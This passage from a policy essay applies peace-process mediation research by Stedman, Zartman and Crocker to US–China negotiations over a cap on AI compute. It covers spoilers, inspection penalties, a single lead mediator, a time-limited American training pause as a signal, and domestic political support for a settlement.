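GSDRC's *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes*, a summary of Stedman's research, adds that a greedy spoiler can be part of a settlement if war brings heavy enough losses. Under a cap, the equivalent loss might be a licence or chip deliveries. Losing either could also marginalize a company or a small state, but it would not stop the United States or China from racing, so the account does not show how to restrain the spoiler that matters most. Stedman attributes the difference between success and failure to outside "custodians" who protect the peace, and these two governments have no custodian above them.

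In one of his cases, the UN threatened to withdraw its peacekeepers from Rwanda to make President Habyarimana carry out the agreement he had signed. The threat put pressure on him but encouraged the extremists outside the agreement, who wanted the peacekeepers gone. If an inspectorate threatened to leave a country because one developer had cheated, it would likewise encourage every other developer that wanted the inspectors out. A penalty should fall on the violator and leave the inspections in place.

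Stedman also asks whether the resistance comes from leaders or followers. Habyarimana hesitated partly because he feared his own supporters. At the AI companies, some of the pressure from employees favours restraint, as their letter of July 2026 showed.

### What mediators can bring with them

The long-running dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua suggests that confidential contact is as useful in compute talks as in peace talks. The bargaining and the commercial data should stay confidential, but the duties have to be clear to everyone who must obey them.

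Crocker's patience also transfers, though his timetable doesn't. When a conflict isn't ripe, Zartman advises mediators to stay available, keep supplying ideas and set aside issues that nobody can yet solve. He calls this advice suggestive rather than tightly theoretical. For compute, staying available would mean keeping a technical team up to date, so that its ideas still fit the newest chips when a government asks for them.

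Zartman and de Soto warn that rival mediators undercut one another because the parties can play them off against each other. They recommend a single lead mediator who consults the others often. The warning applies directly to AI, where the Vatican, Geneva's diplomats, Singapore and the UN could all offer their help.

The same handbook describes a signal that might suit a country in the lead. In 1988 Iraq repeatedly pushed into Iran and then withdrew, to show that it could go further but would rather negotiate. An American pause in training, like the one Lifland proposes, could send a similar message, provided China could see that the pause was real and that the United States could resume. But China might use the time to catch up and offer nothing in return. A short pause with a published end date would limit how much of its lead the United States could lose.

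Domestic audiences can decide the outcome of both peace talks and compute negotiations. Zartman tells mediators to ensure that a settlement has support inside each country, and notes that a leader may fear rivals at home more than the enemy. An American president would have to answer the charge that a cap throws away the country's lead, and Xi would have to answer the charge that it makes China's lag permanent. A mediator can help each leader prepare a truthful explanation of what the country gains, and check that the two explanations are still consistent when the other side's newspapers translate them.
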